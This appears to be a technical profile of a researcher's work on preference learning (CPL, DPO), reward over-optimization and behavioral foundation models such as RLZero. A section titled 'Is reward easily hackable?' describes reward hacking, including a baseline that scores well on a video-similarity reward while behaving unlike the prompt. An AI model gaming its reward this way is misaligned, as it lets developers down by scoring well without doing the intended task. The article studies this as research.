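In an illustrative example that isn't from the paper, an agent is three steps from a goal that gives a reward of 1 on arrival, and the discount factor is 0.9. The best policy collects the reward on its third step, so the current state is worth 0.9² = 0.81. One segment shows a step toward the goal and another shows a step away. Both earn 0, so the summed-reward model predicts that a person is equally likely to prefer either one. The step toward the goal leads to a state worth 0.9, or 0.81 after discounting, so its regret is 0. The step away leads to a state worth 0.729, or about 0.656 after discounting, so its regret is about 0.154. The regret model therefore predicts a preference for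 the step toward the goal, which is what a person would prefer.

According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Knox and colleagues found that the regret model fits a dataset of human preferences better than summed reward does. The same paper proposes training and interfaces that push people toward whichever preference model an algorithm assumes, so how people are asked may also affect the preferences they report. *SP3O* (2026) objects that the regret model requires raters to know or estimate the advantage of each action. Its alternative lies between the two models and assumes only that raters understand what happens under the policy they are watching.

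### Replacing the advantage with the policy

One could fit an advantage function to the preferences and then extract a policy from it, but most functions a network might learn aren't valid advantages. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the setting f-IRL also used, the quantities e^(A\*/α) have to add up to 1 over the actions in each state. They are in fact the best policy's action probabilities:

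$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$$

CPL substitutes the right-hand side into the regret model and trains the policy directly. If the superscripts + and − mark the preferred and rejected segments, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{CPL}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_t\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t^+\mid s_t^+)-\sum_t\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)\Big)$$

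Suppose each segment is one step long and α is 1. If a policy gives the preferred action a probability of 0.6 and the rejected one 0.2, it predicts the person's choice with probability 0.6/(0.6+0.2), or 75%. Training raises that probability, much as it would for an ordinary classifier. Training needs no reward model or value function, and the segments can come from any policy.

With unlimited preferences that follow the regret model, CPL recovers the best policy. In principle, the older approach of learning a reward and then applying reinforcement learning does too, even if it wrongly assumes that preferences depend on summed rewards. Without errors, it would learn the optimal advantage and use it as a reward. The CPL paper proves that this gives the same best policy as the true reward, and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) repeats the point. The practical case for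 CPL is that it avoids the errors and computation of the reinforcement learning stage.

Hejna led the project, and Rafael Rafailov suggested the link between advantages and probabilities. Rafailov and Sikchi contributed equally. According to the paper, Sikchi worked on the theory and experiment design and ran experiments.

### How well CPL works

The main tests used six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, including opening a drawer and picking an object from a bin. The data came from policies that succeeded about half the time. The preference labels were based on the regret of 64-step segments, estimated with an expert agent's value function, so they followed the preference model that CPL assumes. The main baseline, P-IQL, learned a reward from the same labels and then trained a policy on it with the offline method IQL.

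With 10,000 comparisons and direct readings of the robot's state, CPL beat earlier methods on five of the six tasks. With camera images, CPL and P-IQL performed about equally on most tasks. When Hejna and colleagues used a smaller set of segments but compared every pair, CPL won four of the six image tasks and tied another. CPL trained one network with 2.1 million parameters, while P-IQL's networks had 9.6 million. A training run from images took 10.2 hours with CPL and 16.5 hours with P-IQL.

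In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) dispute the theory behind CPL. They point out that the optimal advantage assumes perfect behavior after the action being scored. If a robot steps toward the goal and then wanders off, the first step still gets full credit. They define regret as V\*(s) − Q^π(s, a), which includes the later mistakes of the policy π that produced the data. CPL treats all its data as if the best policy had produced it, so it can wrongly attribute a bad policy's results to bad luck in the environment.

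When Cho and colleagues reran the six tasks on four kinds of dataset, CPL scored below P-IQL in 23 of 24 comparisons, and below plain imitation of the preferred segments in 21. On one bin-picking dataset that mixed better and worse policies, CPL succeeded 1% of the time and P-IQL 51%. The labels may have been noisier than the original ones, because Cho and colleagues skipped a step that improves the regret estimates. The rerun therefore suggests that the published scores depend on clean labels, but it doesn't refute those scores. Their own method, PPL, lowers a segment's score according to how far the policy that produced it later diverges from the learned policy. PPL beat CPL in 22 of the 24 comparisons and P-IQL in 14.

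Hejna and colleagues also used real human preferences on four D4RL datasets, with only 100 or 500 comparisons each. They trained a classifier to predict people's choices between whole segments, then used it to label many more pairs for CPL. The human preferences came from an earlier study, whose method, Preference Transformer, learns a reward model and then runs IQL.

| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
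|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium and expert | 100 | 110 | 109 |
| Walker, medium replay | 72 | 77 | 48 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 89 | 87 | 109 |
| Hopper, medium replay | 60 | 79 | 72 |

CPL was clearly best on one dataset and clearly worst on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the Walker replay preferences don't follow regret, because a single person labeled them using rules planned in advance. That is plausible, but it also means CPL's performance depends on how the raters judge.

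CPL did better in a later test with human judges. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, trained simulated cars to make U-turns and cross intersections. Their judges rated 77% of the CPL policy's behavior as safe, compared with 63% for a version of Safe RLHF, which learns separate models of reward and cost. PreSa, the team's extension of CPL, reached 85%, but it also trained on labels marking which segments were safe.

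### From robots to language models

A language model's answer can be treated as a segment with a single action. Both candidate answers start from the same prompt, so V\* cancels out and the regret and summed-reward models make the same prediction. If probabilities are also measured relative to a reference model, CPL's loss becomes the Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) loss, which Rafailov and others had published a few months earlier.

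DPO is the best-known direct alignment algorithm. These algorithms train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage. They use the fact that the best policy for the RLHF objective is proportional to π_ref e^(r/β), which lets them write the reward as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, they minimize g(z), where

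$$z=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

DPO uses g(z) = −log σ(z), which keeps falling as the gap z grows. IPO uses (z − 1)², which is lowest when the gap is exactly 1. SLiC uses max(0, 1 − z), which is zero for any gap of at least 1.

Regret also matters when an answer consists of many reasoning steps. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies PPL's version of regret to such answers with a method called RePO. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, a small Qwen model trained with RePO had a length-adjusted win rate of 37%, compared with 24% for DPO and 35% for KTO, a method based on how people weigh gains and losses. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, KTO led RePO by 30% to 27%. The training preferences were synthetic, so these results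 support regret as a training objective but are weak evidence of how people judge answers.

### Over-optimization in standard RLHF

A reward model is an imperfect measure of quality. If a language model is trained too hard against it, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which is called reward over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimized language models against these smaller models and tracked the gold score.

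The gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve was approximately

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

with constants a and b fitted to the data. It peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the decline came later. A KL penalty in the objective only stopped the model earlier on the same curve, and didn't give a better score at a given distance.

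Gao and colleagues also found that more preference data helped, but they had no simple formula for how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives one. With M comparisons and a permitted KL divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Returns diminish much as they do when choosing the best of many random draws, where each extra draw adds less. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises log M by 25%, which raises the upper limit on the gain by only about 12%. Letting the KL divergence from the reference model grow beyond roughly log M risks over-optimization. The formula closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, though these used explicit reward models rather than direct alignment.

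### The 2024 study of direct alignment

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that these algorithms also suffer from over-optimization, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit and don't generate new answers during training. Sikchi was one of the paper's five equal first authors, who again decided their order by rolling dice.

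Sikchi and his co-authors trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 pairs of summaries. They trained each size separately with DPO, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. The win rate was the share of a model's summaries of 256 unseen posts that GPT-4 preferred to summaries from the dataset.

For all three algorithms, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. With loose KL settings, many runs peaked after about 25% of the first pass through the data and then got worse. The 1B model moved furthest from its starting point and began to decline almost at once. Larger models declined less, and the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

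IPO was also generally more robust than DPO and SLiC. Rafailov and colleagues connect this with earlier work, including rank-game, in which aiming for a fixed gap made training more stable. SLiC's loss also has a threshold, but it doesn't penalize gaps above it, which may be why SLiC behaved more like DPO.

At a given model size, neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy at telling preferred summaries from rejected ones tracked the win rate, so a developer would have to judge the summaries themselves to find where the win rate peaked. DPO has a known tendency to produce overly long summaries, but penalizing length didn't remove the decline.

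The team fitted Gao's curve to the results, using GPT-4's win rate in place of the gold score. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the square root of the divergence, did about as well as Gao's curve. The results therefore show that the win rate rises and then falls as the divergence grows, but they aren't evidence for Gao's formula in particular.

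The models were small even for 2024 because the team lacked the computing power for larger ones. Robustness tended to increase with size, so it is unclear how much over-optimization would affect frontier models. The judge was another AI model, whose biases could shift the peak. The study also covered only offline training on a fixed set of preferences, and methods that collect new answers during training may behave differently. A smaller check, which used DPO and SLiC to train another model, Gemma 2 2B, on dialogue preferences, showed the same pattern as the main experiments.

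### Why unseen answers can gain probability

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to probabilities that the loss leaves undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the reference model assigns A and B equal probability. The dataset contains one preference for A over B and one for B over A. The loss is lowest when the trained model also assigns A and B equal probability, and so predicts each preference with probability one half.

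The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) both achieve this, with the same DPO loss of 0.69 per comparison. The loss depends only on the ratio between A and B, so it does not stop the model from moving almost all its probability to C, an answer nobody has rated.

The KL penalty in standard RLHF would distinguish the two solutions, because it applies to whatever the model produces. With reference probabilities of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), their KL divergences would be 0.22 and 1.48. DPO's derivation starts from the same penalty, but its loss depends only on the model's probabilities for answers in the dataset. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of all possible answers, which leaves a lot of room for such differences.

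The argument shows that probability can move to unseen answers, but not that it will. To test whether it does, the team trained a small network to choose paths through a tree, using three demonstrations and one preference. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths that were not in the data, although the amount varied a lot between runs of DPO. This is weaker evidence about the language models, because the team couldn't list every possible answer from them and check its probability.

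*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that DPO's problem is different from RLHF's. It says DPO overfits to its training data, since it never uses a reward model to score new answers. It also lists a bias toward out-of-distribution answers among DPO's weaknesses, so the disagreement is partly about terminology. Ordinary overfitting doesn't easily explain a decline that starts a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, before any example repeats.

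The three-answer argument first appeared in the CPL paper, along with a remedy. The remedy multiplies the rejected segment's log-probability by a number λ between 0 and 1, so that raising the probability of both segments lowers the loss. In the example, with α = 1 and λ = 0.5, the loss is 0.88 for probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and 2.40 for (0.01, 0.01, 0.98), so training now favors keeping probability on answers that people have rated.

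The 2024 study didn't test a remedy for language models, but later papers have proposed some. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that the same humped curves are common in direct alignment and adjusts the strength of the KL penalty. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) instead uses importance sampling, which reweights existing data to stand in for samples from another distribution.

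## Agents without task rewards and the move to OpenAI, 2024–2026

The methods above need a reward, demonstrations or preferences for each new task, followed by more training. In August 2024 Sikchi announced an internship in Paris at FAIR, Meta's AI research lab, to work on unsupervised reinforcement learning, which tries to remove both requirements. The agent first learns from experience that contains no task rewards, and must later perform a task as soon as someone describes it.

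Researchers call such an agent a behavioral foundation model. It usually learns features φ(s), which turn each state into a list of numbers (128 of them, for example), and a family of policies π_z, one for every list z of the same length. Training makes each π_z approximately optimal for the reward φ(s)·z. When a user supplies a new reward r, linear regression over logged states finds the z for which φ(s)·z comes closest to r(s), and the agent follows π_z. The features must be able to express the reward. If no combination of them tracks the height of a robot's hand, the regression cannot capture a reward for raising it.

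### Proto Successor Measure: building behaviors from shared parts

Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues (2024), in *Proto Successor Measure*, looked for a set of components from which one could build the behavior of every possible policy. Siddhant Agarwal, another doctoral student at Austin, and Sikchi were equal first authors. They started from the constraint on physically possible visitation distributions that Dual RL also uses. The constraint is linear, so all its solutions have the form

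$$d = b + w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots$$

The bias b and the components φ₁, φ₂ and so on depend only on how the environment works (and, for b, where the agent starts), so only the weights w differ between policies.

A version of the paper's own example has two rooms, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "switch". The agent starts in A, and the discount factor is 0.9. Let w₁ be the discounted share of time it spends staying in A, and w₂ the share it spends staying in B. The constraint then fixes the other two shares:

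$$d(A,\text{switch})=\frac{1-w_1-0.9\,w_2}{1.9},\qquad d(B,\text{switch})=\frac{0.9-0.9\,w_1-w_2}{1.9}$$

Two numbers therefore describe any policy, as long as no share is negative. If the reward is 1 for being in A, the best weights are (1, 0), and the agent never leaves A. If the reward is 1 for being in B, the best weights are (0, 0.9), and the agent spends 0.1 of its discounted time switching out of A and the rest staying in B. The same formulas apply to a new reward, with different best weights.

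With S states and A actions, an exact description needs S(A−1) weights, which is infeasible for a robot with continuous joint angles. The practical method, PSM, uses neural networks and a fixed number of components. It learns successor measures, which are visitation distributions for each starting state and action. Multiplying a policy's successor measure by a reward and summing gives the policy's value function for that reward.

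PSM needs to train on many policies to learn components that suit many policies. It generates them by combining a random seed with a code for the state and using the result to pick an action, so each seed defines one fixed policy. These policies pick unrelated actions in neighboring states, so the samples are very unlikely to include one that walks. The method relies on the learned components to generalize to purposeful behavior.

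For simulated robots, the team used PSM to learn the features φ(s) and then trained a family of policies on them. They tested it on 16 tasks, each scored out of 1,000, using three robot bodies and a point that moves to a given corner. With 128 features, PSM averaged 612, compared with 544 for Forward-Backward (FB), an earlier method from Meta that learns features and policies together. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) later compared the two methods with 512 features in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, where PSM averaged 580 and FB 576. PSM's advantage therefore seems to depend on the setup. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how many components an environment needs.

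### RLZero: from a sentence to a policy

PSM still needs a reward function at test time. Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLZero*, replaced it with a sentence or a video. Six researchers, including Sikchi, were equal first authors. For a prompt such as "do lunges", RLZero works in three steps:

1. **Imagine.** A language encoder converts the prompt into a vector, and a small video model generates 32 frames of the robot doing lunges. The video model learned from unlabeled recordings of the same simulated robot. The encoder, trained on internet videos, supplies the connection between words and motion.
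2. **Project.** The generated frames may be blurry or physically impossible. For each one, RLZero searches the robot's logged experience for the most similar image, using an off-the-shelf image model. It compares short stacks of frames so that the match also reflects speed. The log contains the joint positions and velocities for every image, so the result is a sequence of real states.
3. **Imitate.** RLZero averages the features φ(s) of those states and uses the average as z. The policy π_z is the answer.

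The last step works because of a convenient choice of reward. Let ρ_E be the distribution of the matched states and ρ the distribution of all logged states. If the reward is the ratio ρ_E/ρ, the formula for z becomes

$$z=\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\Big[\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho(s)}\,\varphi(s)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[\varphi(s)\big]$$

The ratio cancels out, so nobody has to estimate it. A version that trained a discriminator to estimate its logarithm did about as well. RLZero skips the first step when given a video from another source, such as YouTube.

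The main test used 25 prompts for four simulated bodies, with five runs per prompt. GPT-4o compared videos of each method's behavior with videos from a weak baseline, which had trained on a score for how well images matched the prompt. RLZero won 104 of 125 comparisons (83.2%). GenRL, which generates the same kind of video as RLZero but then trains a new policy for every prompt, won 96 (76.8%). RLZero's lead in quality was small, but it took about 25 seconds per prompt, compared with three to five hours for GenRL.

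RLZero also scored higher on a measure of how closely the behavior matched the retrieved states, but this measure uses the same ratio as RLZero's reward. The other methods did not optimize for it.

The team compared RLZero with SMODICE on 17 video clips, including many of yoga poses and one of a cat doing a handstand. GPT-4o chose RLZero in 80% of comparisons on a two-dimensional humanoid and in all of them on a three-dimensional one. For the three-dimensional humanoid, the team used a model that Meta had already trained on recordings of human motion, which probably helped with human poses.

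Some prompts failed at the first step because the video model couldn't produce a convincing clip, such as a "kick" for the two-legged Walker. In other cases the image search matched the background instead of the body, or confused Walker's head with its legs, which look almost the same. A user can inspect the generated and matched frames to see what went wrong. RLZero won 84% of comparisons on 19 prompts when it used FB, and 72% when it used Sikchi and Agarwal's own PSM.

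### Is reward "easily hackable"?

In a Bluesky thread about RLZero on December 11, 2024, which a third-party site reproduces, Sikchi (2024) wrote, "Reward is an inconvenient and easily hackable form of task specification." It is inconvenient because few people could write a formula for a task like "strut like a horse", one of the test prompts. An agent hacks a reward when it finds a way to score highly without doing what the designer wanted.

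The RLZero experiments provide some evidence of reward hacking. One baseline trained on a score for how similar its video was to the prompt. By a similar measure, its behavior matched the prompts slightly better than RLZero's (0.936 compared with 0.933), yet it won only 45% of its comparisons. Sikchi and colleagues noticed that the similarity was often high for behavior that looked nothing like the prompt. But they didn't measure hacking separately, and an ordinary training failure could explain some of the losses.

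RLZero removes the hand-written reward but still uses rewards internally. It trains its policies on the rewards φ(s)·z and selects among them using the reward ρ_E/ρ. The exploration data also came from an algorithm that rewards novelty, and the data for the two-dimensional humanoid included practice runs by agents trained on ordinary rewards, such as one for running.

The paper argues that imitation is safer because only one distribution of states matches the imagined behavior exactly. This holds for exact matching, but the shortcut only maximizes the ratio and omits a term that would penalize straying from the logged data. An agent that maximized this reward perfectly could hold whichever pose has the highest ratio and never complete the cartwheel. RLZero probably avoids this problem in practice because it does no optimization after receiving the prompt. It picks one policy from an existing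 family, which leaves little room for the reward over-optimization that Sikchi had helped to study in language models.

Sikchi has continued to work with rewards where they are easy to check. *CogniSQL-R1-Zero* (Gajjar, Sikchi and colleagues, 2025), written with engineers at Dell, describes a language model that turns questions into database queries. Its reward depends only on whether the query returns the right result and whether the answer has the right format. The trained 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered 60% of the questions in the development set of the BIRD benchmark. A wrong query can still return the right result by luck, but this reward is much harder to exploit than a similarity score.

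He was also second author of *CREStE* (2025), a project led by Arthur Zhang on robot navigation without detailed maps. The team trained a wheeled robot to convert camera and laser data into a map of rewards for the ground around it. The rewards are learned from expert routes and from alternative routes that a person has marked as bad. The training objective builds on rank-game's idea of ranking the expert above everything else. In a single test over 1.9 km of an urban trail, the robot needed one human intervention, while the best competing method needed 48 in 1.3 km. When trained without the bad routes, the robot needed far more help in the shorter tests, with 8.6 interventions per 100 meters in one park instead of none.

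### Fast adaptation: searching for a better policy

The policy that a behavioral foundation model returns immediately is rarely the best one it contains. In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, the paper from the FAIR internship, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) traced this to several causes. The features may not capture all of the reward, as in the raised-hand example. The logged data may contain few of the states that earn reward, which makes the regression inaccurate. Training one network to provide good policies for every z also leaves many of them imperfect.

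The team kept the policy network fixed and searched for a better z, which has only a few hundred numbers. The usual remedy is to keep training the whole network on the new task, but it has millions of parameters, and the first updates often destroy what it has learned. The team proposed two ways to search for z.

ReLA (Residual Latent Adaptation) keeps the model's value estimate and trains a small network to predict its error. It then moves z in the direction that raises the corrected estimate. LoLA (Lookahead Latent Adaptation) learns no new value function. It starts several attempts from the same state, each with a slightly different z, and scores each one as LOOP scored its plans, by its discounted rewards plus the model's value estimate for the last state. It moves z toward the attempts that beat the average of the others. Unlike LOOP's short plans, these attempts last 100 or 250 steps,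 so with a discount factor of 0.98, the final estimate has a weight of only 0.13 or 0.006, and removing it made little difference.

The experiments covered 64 simulated tasks and four behavioral foundation models, including PSM and FB. After 20 episodes, LoLA had improved on the initial policies by about 10% on the simpler bodies and 40% on Meta's humanoid. Training the whole policy network caused much larger initial drops in performance than the search did, and on the humanoid it wiped out the learned behavior within a few steps. The comparison used the settings that worked best across these same tasks, so the gains on a new task might be smaller.

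LoLA improved almost steadily, but before each attempt it has to return the robot to an exact earlier state, including its speed. This is possible in a simulator but not with a real robot in mid-stride. ReLA doesn't need such resets, but its performance dropped before improving on some tasks, especially the ones with the moving point.

Searching for z can't add a behavior that the family lacks, so the features still matter. Jajoo and colleagues asked whether learning them really requires methods as complicated as PSM. Their alternative, RLDP, trains the features to predict the next few states from the current state and the actions. Used alone, this objective has a flaw, because a network that gives every state the same features makes perfect predictions. In the experiments, the features did become more and more alike during training. RLDP therefore adds a penalty,

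$$\big\|\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi(s)\varphi(s)^\top]-I\,\big\|^2$$

where I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when the features are uncorrelated and equally large on average.

In the comparison with 512 features, RLDP averaged 586, about the same as PSM and FB, though it scored 493 to FB's 977 on the Walker flip task. On the narrow D4RL datasets, it beat every other method on five of six tasks. RLDP learns its features only from recorded transitions, while PSM and FB estimate where various policies would go, including policies that choose actions missing from the dataset. RLDP is the simpler method, and its team included both of PSM's first authors. It weakens the case for PSM as a practical algorithm but not the mathematics behind it.

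### At OpenAI

On his website, Sikchi says he is a research scientist at OpenAI and describes his goal as "pushing the limits of Interactive Agent Learning". The site doesn't give his start date, his team or what he has worked on at the company. His start date isn't clear from his papers either, since the RLDP paper from March 2026 still lists him under UT Austin.
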